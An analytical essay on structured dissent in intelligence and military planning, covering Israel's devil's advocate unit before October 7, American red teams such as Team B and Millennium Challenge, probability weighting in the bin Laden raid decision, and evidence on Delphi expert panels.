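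The record is also unimpressive by the standard of competition. Shmuel Even and colleagues conclude from their own cases that the critics had little ability to change estimates or army policy. The navy did not answer Kashi's letter, and the research division ignored the procedure for the Egypt paper. The other channel for dissent, publishing a personal opinion, was little better. Kashi had used it in earlier posts, but no other analyst in the research division used it on Lebanon before the withdrawal.

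Sternberg and colleagues find that the unit is more effective the more the head of Aman trusts the head of the unit, which they offer as an explanation for its ups and downs. This is plausible, since a critic with no authority needs the support of someone who has it. But they drew on interviews with former heads of the unit and of Aman, who may remember the unit as effective in the years when everyone got on well. A chief may also come to trust a critic who has already proved useful. The book's observation that the unit has lasted five decades is even weaker evidence of its effectiveness, because it would be embarrassing to abolish a unit set up in response to a national disaster.

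Aman could test these claims. Each year it could list the estimates it most wants challenged and draw lots to decide which ones the unit reviews. Outside readers who don't know the result of the draw would then grade the final versions on whether they state their assumptions and include plausible alternatives that the first draft left out. Aman could also count how often the division asked for new intelligence or changed a probability, and check whether those changes turned out to be improvements. If the reviewed estimates look just like the others, the unit isn't creating useful competition.

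The role of trust is harder to test because nobody can assign a head of Aman at random. But the 2008 procedure lets either the head of Aman or the head of research lead the discussion of a counter-paper, so Aman could also choose between them by lot. The result would show whether the chief's attention matters, which is close to what Sternberg and colleagues claim. With a few counter-papers a year, a clear answer would take decades, so the test would also have to include the unit's ordinary papers.

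### September 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Most Israeli officials had believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The unit's head had told them otherwise, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the television station Channel 12:

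| Date in 2023 | Form of the warning | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| September 21 | Paper | Decision-makers in the army and government |
| September 26 | Paper | Decision-makers in the army and government |
| September 26 | Speech | Aman's annual strategic assessment session |
| September 27 | Argument in a weekly debate | The head of Aman |

The officer's main claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He thought Hamas was alarmed by Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs that the Palestinian Authority, its rival in the West Bank, was recovering.

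This account rests only on press reports of a letter that the officer wrote on December 3, two months after the attack, when he had every reason to remember his warnings as clear. Channel 12 quoted the letter but not the two papers. The quoted passages contain no date and do not mention an invasion. Earlier confrontations with Hamas had mostly consisted of rocket fire from Gaza and Israeli air strikes, so even if the officer remembered his warnings perfectly, a minister could have believed them and still prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

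The reported argument also concerned Hamas's motives rather than its preparations. Soldiers who watched the border had seen signs of an attack, and a paper that added their reports to the argument would have been harder to dismiss. Kashi's reasoning about Iran likewise became much stronger once he had found the reports of missiles.

Researchers disagree about why the wider system failed. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *Between Two Failures*, argues that 1973 was mainly a failure of assessment, whereas in 2023 Israel had also neglected critical sources of intelligence. He finds that the mechanisms for review and doubt failed in both years. Yossi Kuperwasser, in *The "Perfect Storm"*, thinks that Israel had enough information in 2023 but misjudged what it meant, because analysts and politicians shared an unrealistic picture of Hamas. These explanations imply different remedies. If Bar-Joseph is right,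 better critics would have helped less, because some of the intelligence they needed had not been collected.

Other explanations go back further. Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eran argue in *How Did Warning of War Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?* that over several decades Aman stopped organising its work around warning of war. Asaf Heller, in *The Road to the Intelligence Failure*, describes a shift towards tactics, technology and support for operations, at the expense of understanding other societies and their strategies. In such an organisation, a critic whose argument rested on how Hamas saw Saudi diplomacy would have few colleagues able to engage with it.

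The theory about trust explains little here. Aharon Haliva, the head of Aman at the time, had supported the publication of the book on the unit, and according to the officer's letter, the last warning came in a debate held before him. Haliva may still have had little confidence in this officer, but respect for the unit and a personal hearing were evidently not enough.

The army has since investigated itself, and in 2025 its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to examine those investigations. All Israel's *IDF report on its investigations into Oct 7 failures delayed* reported that the army had put off publication because it was preparing to take Gaza City. The conclusions of Turgeman's committee came out in November 2025. At the end of that year, the government had still not appointed a state commission of inquiry like Agranat's. Such a commission could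 have questioned politicians as well as officers about what they did with the two papers.

Such an inquiry should also check how often the unit had been wrong. After a disaster, people look for the warning that came true and forget the others. If the unit had predicted a confrontation with Hamas every autumn, a minister would have learned very little from four more warnings in September.

### How much should an objection count?

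Suppose 2% of Aman's estimates are badly wrong. If the unit objected to every estimate, each one it objected to would still have a 2% chance of being badly wrong, and a busy minister would have no reason to read one of the unit's papers before another. The AI critic that objects to everything has the same problem.

Now suppose that the unit objects to 60% of the estimates that are badly wrong and 10% of the others. These figures are invented, but they show what a fairly good critic could achieve:

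| Out of 1,000 estimates | Badly wrong | Not badly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit objects | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| The unit does not object | 8 | 882 | 890 |

When the unit objects, the chance of a serious error is 12 out of 110, or about 11%. When it doesn't, the chance is 8 out of 890, or 0.9%. The unit is wrong in about eight of every nine objections, yet an objection raises the estimated chance of a serious error more than fivefold. The remark that the alternative view seldom proves right is therefore consistent with a useful unit, but also with a useless one, whose objections would be wrong 98% of the time. Telling the two apart requires a record of all the objections, including the forgotten ones.

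Whether 11% is enough to act on depends on what acting costs and how much loss it averts. In the earlier example of a neighbour's troops, the threshold for calling up the reserves was 5%. If a badly wrong estimate here means that an attack is coming, the minister should ignore the 2% and act on the 11%. If a call-up costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 20, responding to all 110 objections costs 110 and saves 12 × 20 = 240. If the call-up averts only half as much, the saving falls to 120, which is only slightly more than the cost.

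More generally, the unit's opinion should change a minister's decision only when a precaution costs between 0.9% and 11% of the loss it would avert. Below that range, the precaution is worth taking even if the unit has no objection, and above it, the precaution isn't worth taking even if the unit objects.

The benefit disappears quickly if the unit objects too often. If it objected to 30% of the sound estimates instead of 10%, an objection would raise the estimated chance of serious error to only about 4%, and the minister should not call up the reserves. The head of Aman could easily cause this by demanding more counter-papers. Shmuel Even and colleagues note that people get used to warnings, and on these figures they would be justified in taking the unit's objections less seriously.

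It also matters whether the critics believe what they write. When the head of Aman orders a counter-paper, as Yadlin did on Egypt, its existence shows only that somebody asked for it. The useful evidence came months later, when the analysts asked the critics for their own opinion. Laboratory groups respond better to sincere dissenters than to assigned ones, but even a minister who reads both kinds of paper with equal care has a reason to ask what the critics believe, because an ordered paper doesn't show it. Every counter-paper could end with the unit's own estimate of the probability that its conclusion is true.

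In September 2023, keeping more soldiers near the Gaza border for a few weeks would have been a small burden compared with the losses on October 7, so it might have been worth doing at a probability of 11% or even 2%. But someone had to imagine those losses to make that calculation. Officials who expected rockets at worst would have seen little use for extra infantry at the fence, however likely they thought a confrontation was. A description of the attack and of what might stop it would have been more useful to them than a higher probability.

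### The American attempt

American officials also considered devil's advocacy after the 1973 war, and they began by trying it out. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, who coordinated the intelligence agencies for CIA director William Colby, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Officials tried the role at least twice more while they studied whether to make it permanent.

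Many senior officers disliked the idea, and some of their reasons were good. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, with a second opinion that analysts had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who led the officers responsible for national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. Carver's objection is fair only if the critic opposes everything rather than choosing when to object.

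In February 1975 Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise. A senior officer would play devil's advocate only when an estimate was unusually important, was clearly controversial, or could do serious harm if it was wrong. The last condition makes sense, because when an error could do more harm, a smaller chance of error justifies a second look. But Carver would have decided when to appoint the advocate, and his own officers were in charge of the estimates. There is no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

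The Israeli unit did not need permission to object in September 2023, which is an advantage over Wilson's plan. American intelligence got a comparable standing group only after it, too, was surprised. Two days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the CIA's director asked for a "red cell" that would think unconventionally.

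## Red teams in three American cases

American red teams do three kinds of work, each with a well-known case. They may attack an assessment, as Team B did in 1976; play the enemy, as in the Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002; or review the evidence for a decision before a leader makes it, as in the search for Osama bin Laden in 2011. Ideally, the reviewers have not worked on that evidence before. "Red teaming" an AI model is a different activity, which usually means searching for prompts that produce harmful outputs.

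### Team B and the Soviet missiles

In the 1970s, the American intelligence agencies wrote a joint annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates had understated the Soviet threat, and it proposed a rival analysis. William Colby, the CIA's director, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the experiment had three outside panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

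In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA later released, the panel acknowledged that officials had "deliberately selected" its members from experts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel had twelve weeks to find out whether someone could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied.

Team B mainly criticized the analysts for mirror imaging, which meant assuming that Soviet leaders shared most Americans' view that nuclear war would be mutual suicide. Team B held that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war, and that they were seeking superiority in every branch of their forces, with no real competition for money from the civilian economy. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

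Some of Team B's reasoning was poor. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had not seen a working system. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. But failing to find something is never evidence that it exists. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the system existed, and a 30% chance that American intelligence would have spotted it if it did. Not spotting it would lower the chance that it existed from 20% to about 15%. Team B had a better argument when it objected that the estimates put the chance of Soviet success over ten years at practically zero. It wanted a review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", although nobody had held Team B to that standard.

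### What Soviet records showed

In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig compared the American estimates with Soviet documents. One important question was how accurately Soviet missiles could hit American missile silos, which is usually measured by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Before Team B, American intelligence put this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Team B claimed the missiles were more accurate. The agencies disputed this at first, but their later estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. The true figure was 650 to 700 metres.

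The official estimate was already too alarming, and the revision made it less accurate. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the real missiles scattered their warheads over roughly three times the area that the revised estimate implied. The agencies also overestimated the next generation of missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force did not have the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier until 1991, and then only barely.

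A separate Team B report covered missile accuracy, so it was part of the technical work that the Senate committee admired. The committee found "mutual give-and-take" between the technical panels and the agencies, and thought the panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. It examined the process and did not try to judge whose estimates were right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. Podvig's figures support his objection, although they also count against Team B.

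Team B was right that the estimates of the 1960s had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. But by the mid-1970s, when the board appointed the panel to correct that error, the agencies' estimates had become too high. The 1974 estimate projected between 7,000 and 14,000 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s, while Soviet planners were aiming for 6,200 to 6,500.

The evidence on Soviet intentions is more mixed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a study for the Pentagon that drew on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. They confirmed Team B's view that Soviet leaders had wanted more missiles than the United States had. But they also said that those leaders feared an American first strike, and that a 1968 Defence Ministry study had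 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. A general who was at a 1972 exercise said that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise. The interviews also suggest that missile manufacturers pushed the armed forces to take weapons the generals had not asked for. Former officials have reasons to describe their country as defensive, and the study's sponsor was not fully persuaded about the manufacturers, but Podvig's documents support the interviews on both points.

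The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing mirror imaging and the habit of looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation, and argues that American analysts still make some of these mistakes. The general warning is sound, but Soviet leaders did dread nuclear war, so on the most important question, assuming they thought like Americans was closer to the truth than Team B's alternative.

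The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the panel on Soviet objectives. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with those estimates. His reply justifies using the panel as a source of arguments. But the panel's conclusion was weak evidence, because members chosen for their disagreement could be expected to object. Only a finding that the estimates were about right would have been informative.

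Wallop wanted separate teams of analysts, each making the best case it could. On that principle, the board should also have appointed a panel that thought the estimates were too alarming. That panel might have questioned whether the 470-metre figure was too alarming as well.

### Millennium Challenge

Team B tried to describe how an enemy thinks, while a red team in a war game has to act on its description and see what happens. In July and August 2002 the American military ran an exercise to assess "rapid decisive operations", a plan for beating an enemy quickly with better information and precise attacks. The exercise involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations and combined real troops with computer simulation. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, called Red.

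Van Riper wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) days after the exercise ended, and the Pentagon declassified it in 2024. By his account, the American side, called Blue, sent him an ultimatum with a July 27 deadline and ignored two attempts to open talks. Its ships were already in the Gulf because the controllers had let them sail in unopposed. He decided that an attack was coming and that he had to strike first. On July 26 he rehearsed with about two-thirds of his aircraft, and Blue did not react.

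He then attacked with aircraft, missiles, fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* reports that the attack overwhelmed the fleet's radar and sank 16 ships in a day. The controllers ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They later found an error in the simulation that had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer assessing the damage therefore removed every hit by such missiles, which saved only one ship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the smallest fleet that would let Blue continue.

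Van Riper had played in many war games and expected a reset. His more serious complaint was about what happened from July 29, when the exercise director began giving orders to Red's chief of staff over his head:

- Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that didn't work, the controllers would simply turn them off.
- The director barred Red from using chemical weapons, although Red's strategy relied on them.
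- Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four islands, so the controllers had Red's forces surrender two of them.
- Blue could not find Red's commander, so the controllers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on August 9.

The controllers had practical reasons for limiting Red. Real paratroopers and marines were due to land at set times and places, and the landings could not be delayed until the simulated battle went well for Blue. The controllers told Van Riper that Blue had not yet created the conditions for a landing, so they had to adjust Red's forces to match the live events. They also restricted Red's night attacks because they had too few staff to run the simulation around the clock.

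Van Riper accepted that Blue might not be at fault, because Red's forces might have been too strong from the start or the simulation might have left Red with more forces than it should have had. But the simulation had also favoured Blue, which fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles, 67 more than would have existed in 2007 even on generous assumptions.

The organisers' statements support much of this account. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts so far. But the command also acknowledged that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", in a passage quoted in *Millennium Challenge 2002* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It was reasonable to refloat the fleet to train thousands of troops, but not to use the scripted battles to assess the concept, because Blue could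 no longer lose them.

The exercise also produced a clear example of mirror imaging. The staff who worked out the effects of Blue's attacks assumed that once Blue had bombed Red's communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned for this by using couriers, and by signaling with lights on airfield towers instead of radio. Blue's own database contained information about his methods. An opponent who exploited the mistake probably did more to correct it than a written warning would have.

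Even so, Red's early win shows that such an attack could work, but not how likely it was to succeed. If a plan fails against a clever enemy one time in ten, a single unscripted game has a 10% chance of exposing the weakness, while ten games have about a 65% chance. The command spent more than two years preparing one huge exercise that it could not afford to repeat. It would have learned more about the concept from a series of small simulated games in which Red could do as it liked, followed by a scripted exercise for the troops.

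### The Abbottabad compound

By the spring of 2011 the CIA had found a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, by following a man it believed to be bin Laden's former courier. The evidence suggested that bin Laden lived there, but the resident could also have been a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. President Barack Obama had to decide whether to order a raid.

Obama's advisers disagreed about the odds that bin Laden was in the compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects their estimates from journalists' accounts. The head of the CIA team looking for bin Laden said 95%, most people said about 80%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. A few estimates were as low as 40% or 30%, and Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the lowest to a red team. Bob Woodward, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), reported that Michael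 Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, put the odds at 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and reportedly treated the odds as 50-50. On television a week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a president who must act now should reduce such a range to one number. If one urn holds 40% red marbles and another holds 80%, someone who draws a marble without knowing which urn is which has a 60% chance of getting a red one. If the 80% figure seems twice as credible as the 40% figure, the chance is 67%. In the same way, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the president should use their average, 69%.

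They would give the red team less weight because it was told to question the evidence, which made its estimate deliberately low. If so, the team was closer to a devil's advocate than to an independent reviewer, and its estimate has the same weakness as the counter-papers that the head of Israeli intelligence orders from his critics. If its members had been asked what they thought, their 40% would have deserved as much weight as anyone's.

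Leaving out the 40% estimate raises the average to 78%. Leaving out the 95%, on the suspicion that the head of the search had become attached to the theory, lowers it to 60%. Leaving out both gives 70%. If the president would order the raid at anything above 50%, he should order it in every case, so arguing over whose figure is right would not change his decision.

A more useful question is what the president might learn by waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations in which the chance that the target is in the house is 70% today but could change within a month. To put a value on waiting, suppose a successful raid is worth 100 points and no raid is worth 0. The president should go ahead above 50% if raiding the wrong house is worth −100 points, but only above 75% if it is worth −300.

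| What the month may bring | Value of waiting, 50% threshold | Value of waiting, 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely | 0 | 7 |
| A 5% chance of ruling him out, a 75% chance of moving to 80%, a 20% chance of moving to 50% | 5 | 15 |
| A 15% chance of ruling him out, a 35% chance of confirming he is there, a 50% chance of learning nothing | 15 | 35 |

In the last row with the 50% threshold, raiding now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 points. If the president waits, there is a 35% chance that success becomes certain, which adds 35 points on average, and a 50% chance that he faces the same 40-point gamble, which adds 20. In the remaining 15% of cases he calls off the raid and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 55 points, 15 more than raiding now.

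The president has to weigh this against the risk that bin Laden will notice the surveillance and leave. If the Americans would see him leave, each percentage point of that risk reduces the benefit of waiting by 0.7 points, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk over the month is below about 21%. In the first row, with the same threshold, waiting is never worthwhile. All three rows start at 70%, so a president who knows only that number can't tell whether to wait.

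With the 75% threshold, the weights can matter, because the president would hold back at 69% but go ahead at 78%. The red team's figure could therefore determine whether he goes ahead. But new information is also worth most in this case.

Averaging works best when everyone has seen the same evidence, which Friedman and Zeckhauser think was roughly true here. In another of their examples, two analysts start with a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and says 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and says 40%. The average is 35%, but each would give a higher figure if they knew what the other knew. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives 84%.

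Advisers who know that someone will average their answers may also exaggerate. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that leaders can give less weight to those who do. Taking the median is a simpler protection. The median here is 70%, and it would still be 70% if the head of the search had said 99%.

A different objection is that the president didn't need a better number. *The Point of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama had concluded the odds were 50-50, and stresses his remark that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty". On this view, he had to choose without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and precise figures obscured that. The objection is fair when analysts give a figure without explaining its basis. But Obama still had to decide whether the chance was good enough to justify a raid, and analysts could have described the uncertainty in a form he could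 use by telling him how much the figure might change in a month.

American forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound in May 2011. That doesn't show that 95% was the best estimate, because events with a 40% chance also happen fairly often.

### The evidence that red teams help

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, which makes them a poor sample. Nobody would write a history of a red team that found nothing wrong with a plan, or of one that delayed a good plan for a week with bad objections.

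Better evidence is hard to find outside cybersecurity, where a tester either breaks into a system or doesn't. Oren (2026) argues in *Maximize Your Returns* that the US Army should put trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions because they improve critical thinking and mission success. The evidence is Army doctrine, historical cases and interviews with military experts. These sources can suggest how a red team might help, but they can't show that it did without a comparison to similar units that had no red team.

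Former members disagree about what the work achieved. In War on the Rocks, a former member of Central Command's red team describes exposing weak assumptions before they became part of war plans, and regrets that the military stopped investing in such teams. In *On Red Team's Closure*, a graduate of the Army's red-team programme, writing as logos52, thinks the Army was right to close the programme because its methods often slowed decisions. Both could be right, since finding a flaw takes time. Neither writer says how many plans changed or whether the changes helped.

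Secrecy makes counting harder. Van Riper's report stayed secret for more than twenty years, and parts of it are still blacked out. Outsiders rarely see a plan both before and after a red team has criticised it, so the most relevant controlled evidence still comes from laboratory studies of devil's advocates, mostly with students.

Oren's proposal would allow a better test. The Army has many battalions, and they regularly train against professional opposing forces. The Army could draw lots to decide which battalions get a red-team member first, as in the test suggested for Israeli intelligence. It could then compare how long battalions with and without one take to plan, and whether their plans identify the weaknesses that the opposing force later exploits.

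### Independence and power

A 2016 American doctrine note, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, advises keeping red teams independent of the main planners and the intelligence staff. Millennium Challenge is a good argument for that advice, because Joint Forces Command was testing its own concept and its exercise director could overrule Red. A senior adviser to Blue also took control of where Red kept its chemical weapons. An exercise can't show whether a plan works if the enemy takes some of its orders from the side being tested.

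Team B met the standard of independence from the analysts it criticised, but it still went wrong. The board that asked for it already thought the analysts' estimates were too mild. A red team therefore also needs some independence from whoever asks for it, at least in the choice of members.

Team B was also the only one of the three with powerful backing throughout. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate outsiders, and someone leaked one-sided details to the press. Moynihan observed that within about a year, Team B's view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy." By contrast, Israel's in-house critics have usually been ignored by their colleagues, even with a formal right to a written reply.

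## Delphi panels, from bomb estimates to policy advice

Famous speakers have an advantage over junior ones in a face-to-face debate like the one between Team B and the agencies. Delphi panels are meant to remove that advantage by collecting answers anonymously and in writing. Organisers mostly use these panels when data are scarce and experts disagree, so it may be years before anyone can check the answer.

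### Seven experts and the atom bomb

RAND's first Delphi study, in 1951, asked how many atomic bombs, each about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The study stayed top secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer then described the method publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

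Every expert received the same question and background material, including production figures and target locations. They then went through the usual rounds of private answers and anonymous summaries. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organiser also invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it.

*Making a risky decision without data to guide you* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports that the first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After five rounds, a week apart, the range had narrowed to 167 to 360, and the median had risen from 200 to 276.

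Nobody ever found out whether 276 was close to the true number. The range of 167 to 360 covers only the opinions of seven people after they had seen one another's answers. The true number could lie outside it, though a military planner might assume otherwise. Mukherjee adds that the experts could have talked between rounds, so their answers may not have been fully anonymous.

### How opinions narrow around a wrong answer

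In 1968, Dalkey tested whether the rounds make answers more accurate by asking students questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. The improvement was small, and the spread of answers shrank much more than the error did. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence".

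Dalkey's explanation was that people far from the median were the most likely to change their answers, while those who kept theirs tended to be more accurate to begin with. For example, say that five experts estimate how many tanks a neighbour has near the border:

280, 300, 320, 600, 900

The mean is 480 and the median is 320. The first three experts keep their answers. The other two move halfway to the median, to 460 and 610, which lowers the mean to 394. If the neighbour has 300 tanks, the error of the mean has fallen from 180 to 94. But if the neighbour has 900 tanks, and the last expert knew this from a report the others hadn't seen, the error has risen from 420 to 506. The answers are the same in both cases, and their range shrinks from 620 to 330.

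The students' disagreement before any feedback was more informative. On the questions where groups rated their own competence highest, the median was typically off by about 15% when the first answers were close together and by a factor of nearly five when they were far apart. Some of these averages come from few questions, but the pattern is a good reason to publish the first-round spread along with the final answer. In the bomb study, that would have meant telling the planner that the first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000.

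### Which parts of the procedure help

The gain might come just from thinking again. Dalkey tested this by having two groups answer 20 questions twice without feedback, while a third group saw the median and the middle half of the first answers.

| Between the first and second answers | Closer to the truth | Same | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought again a day later | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Thought again half an hour later | 4 | 9 | 7 |
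| Saw a summary of the group's answers | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Dalkey thought this showed clearly that feedback matters. But when the first two groups saw a summary, one improved on 9 questions and got worse on 5, while the other improved on 6 and got worse on 6. The 89 to 51 result is fairly good evidence that a round with feedback helps, but these smaller experiments are weak evidence that a second attempt without feedback would not help.

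More rounds may not help either. In one experiment with four rounds, the answers were most accurate in the second.

Dalkey asked the members of one group with unusual answers to explain them, passed the explanations on, and found no more improvement than in a group that saw only numbers. But these students were mostly guessing, so the others could learn little from their reasons. Dalkey expected that hard information might have a different effect. The expert who has read the report on 900 tanks can correct the group only by giving a reason, because the number alone looks like a mistake to the others.

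Anonymity is the feature of Delphi whose effect is hardest to isolate. Dalkey had two groups of five answer some questions by questionnaire and others in a meeting. The questionnaires produced the better answer on 13 questions and the meetings on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also had four rounds and a statistical summary when they used questionnaires, but had to try to reach a consensus when they met, so even a clear difference would not have shown that anonymity caused it. A better test would give every group the same rounds and attach names to the answers in only half of the groups.

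### Comparisons with averages and meetings

Averaging people's first answers takes less work than running a Delphi panel, so the extra rounds are worthwhile only if they produce better answers. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright tallied the experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi panels beat simple averages in twelve studies and lost in two, with two ties. They beat ordinary meetings in five and lost in one, again with two ties. They had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

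A count like this doesn't show how large the advantage was, and it depends on which studies are included. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, excluded two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. That reduced Delphi's lead over meetings to three studies against one.

Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison, giving ten factual questions with percentages as answers to 227 students in 44 groups. A quarter of the groups held a meeting, and a quarter used a two-round Delphi panel. Another quarter were nominal groups, whose members estimate alone, talk, and estimate alone again. The rest used a prediction market, in which people bet on the answer. Eight experts they consulted had all expected meetings to do no better than any other method.

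Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi panels beat meetings on two questions and matched them on eight, while the markets did worse than meetings on three. The experiment had only eleven groups per method, so it could have missed small or moderate differences. Delphi was the only method that clearly improved on a simple average of people's first answers.

The task may have understated what discussion can do, because the researchers chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. When one member knows something important, as in the exercise with the airline pilots, averaging everyone's answers can't reveal it to the others. But the experiments with hidden facts show that meetings often fail to reveal it too, so a panel that exchanges written reasons might do best in such cases.

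Students in the experiment rated talking in person more favourably than communicating by computer. But Dalkey had reported from experience that groups accept a Delphi result more readily than a consensus reached by talking. Perhaps officials who have been in many bad meetings value anonymity more than students who spend an hour with strangers.

RAND itself published the harshest attack on the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called it "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and wanted to replace it with proper questionnaires and experiments. He objected that organisers had no repeatable rule for choosing "experts" and presented their raw opinions as systematic predictions. Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that many Delphi studies were bad, but that this was no argument against the method. Joseph Coates replied that Delphi was a last resort for problems too complex to model,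 and that it was valuable for producing useful ideas rather than correct answers.

The later experiments answer part of Sackman's criticism, since they suggest that the rounds usually help a little. They are much weaker evidence about Delphi as governments and companies use it. Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original idea, which makes the results hard to generalise. Testing Coates's defence, like testing the defence of scenarios, requires a separate measure, such as independent readers' ratings of the ideas.

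A more recent procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), restores discussion. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the chance that the truth lies between the two extremes. The group then sees all the answers and discusses why they differ, which often reveals that people have understood the question differently. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second estimate in private, and the organiser averages these second estimates.

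Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people, who estimated 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always better than the individuals' estimates, and the second estimates were better than the first. Everyone took part in a discussion, so the study can't show that discussion works better than the written feedback of an ordinary Delphi panel.

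### Questions with no outcome to check

American intelligence had a panel method for studying Soviet strategic objectives, the subject that Team B argued about. *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* broke the subject down into many small judgments, each of which experts could express as a number. The Soviet archives eventually made it possible to check some judgments of that kind, but some panels answer questions that no later event will settle, such as how much a city should spend on parks.

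Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for such questions in 1970. Members of an ordinary panel try to find the best single answer, whereas members of a policy Delphi try to produce the strongest opposing views on an issue and the arguments for each. They rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility. This is useful because two people may reject the same plan for different reasons. One may think it would be wrong, while the other would love it but thinks it can't work. The organiser chooses members who disagree with each other, and whoever asked for advice makes the decision.

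Doctors use panels for decisions that are partly about facts and partly about values. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* describes the Delphi process and the nominal group as the two common methods. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, combined them to judge when an operation is appropriate. Nine doctors read a review of the evidence and privately rate how appropriate the operation is, from 1 to 9, for many types of patient. They then meet, see how the ratings were spread, discuss them and rate again. The operation counts as appropriate for a type of patient if the median rating is at least 7 and the panel isn't badly split.

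In 1998 Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked whether separate panels reach the same conclusions. They set up three panels for heart surgery and procedures to open blocked heart arteries, and three for hysterectomy. Any two heart panels agreed in 94% to 96% of cases on whether treatment would be inappropriate. For hysterectomy, agreement was between 70% and 88%.

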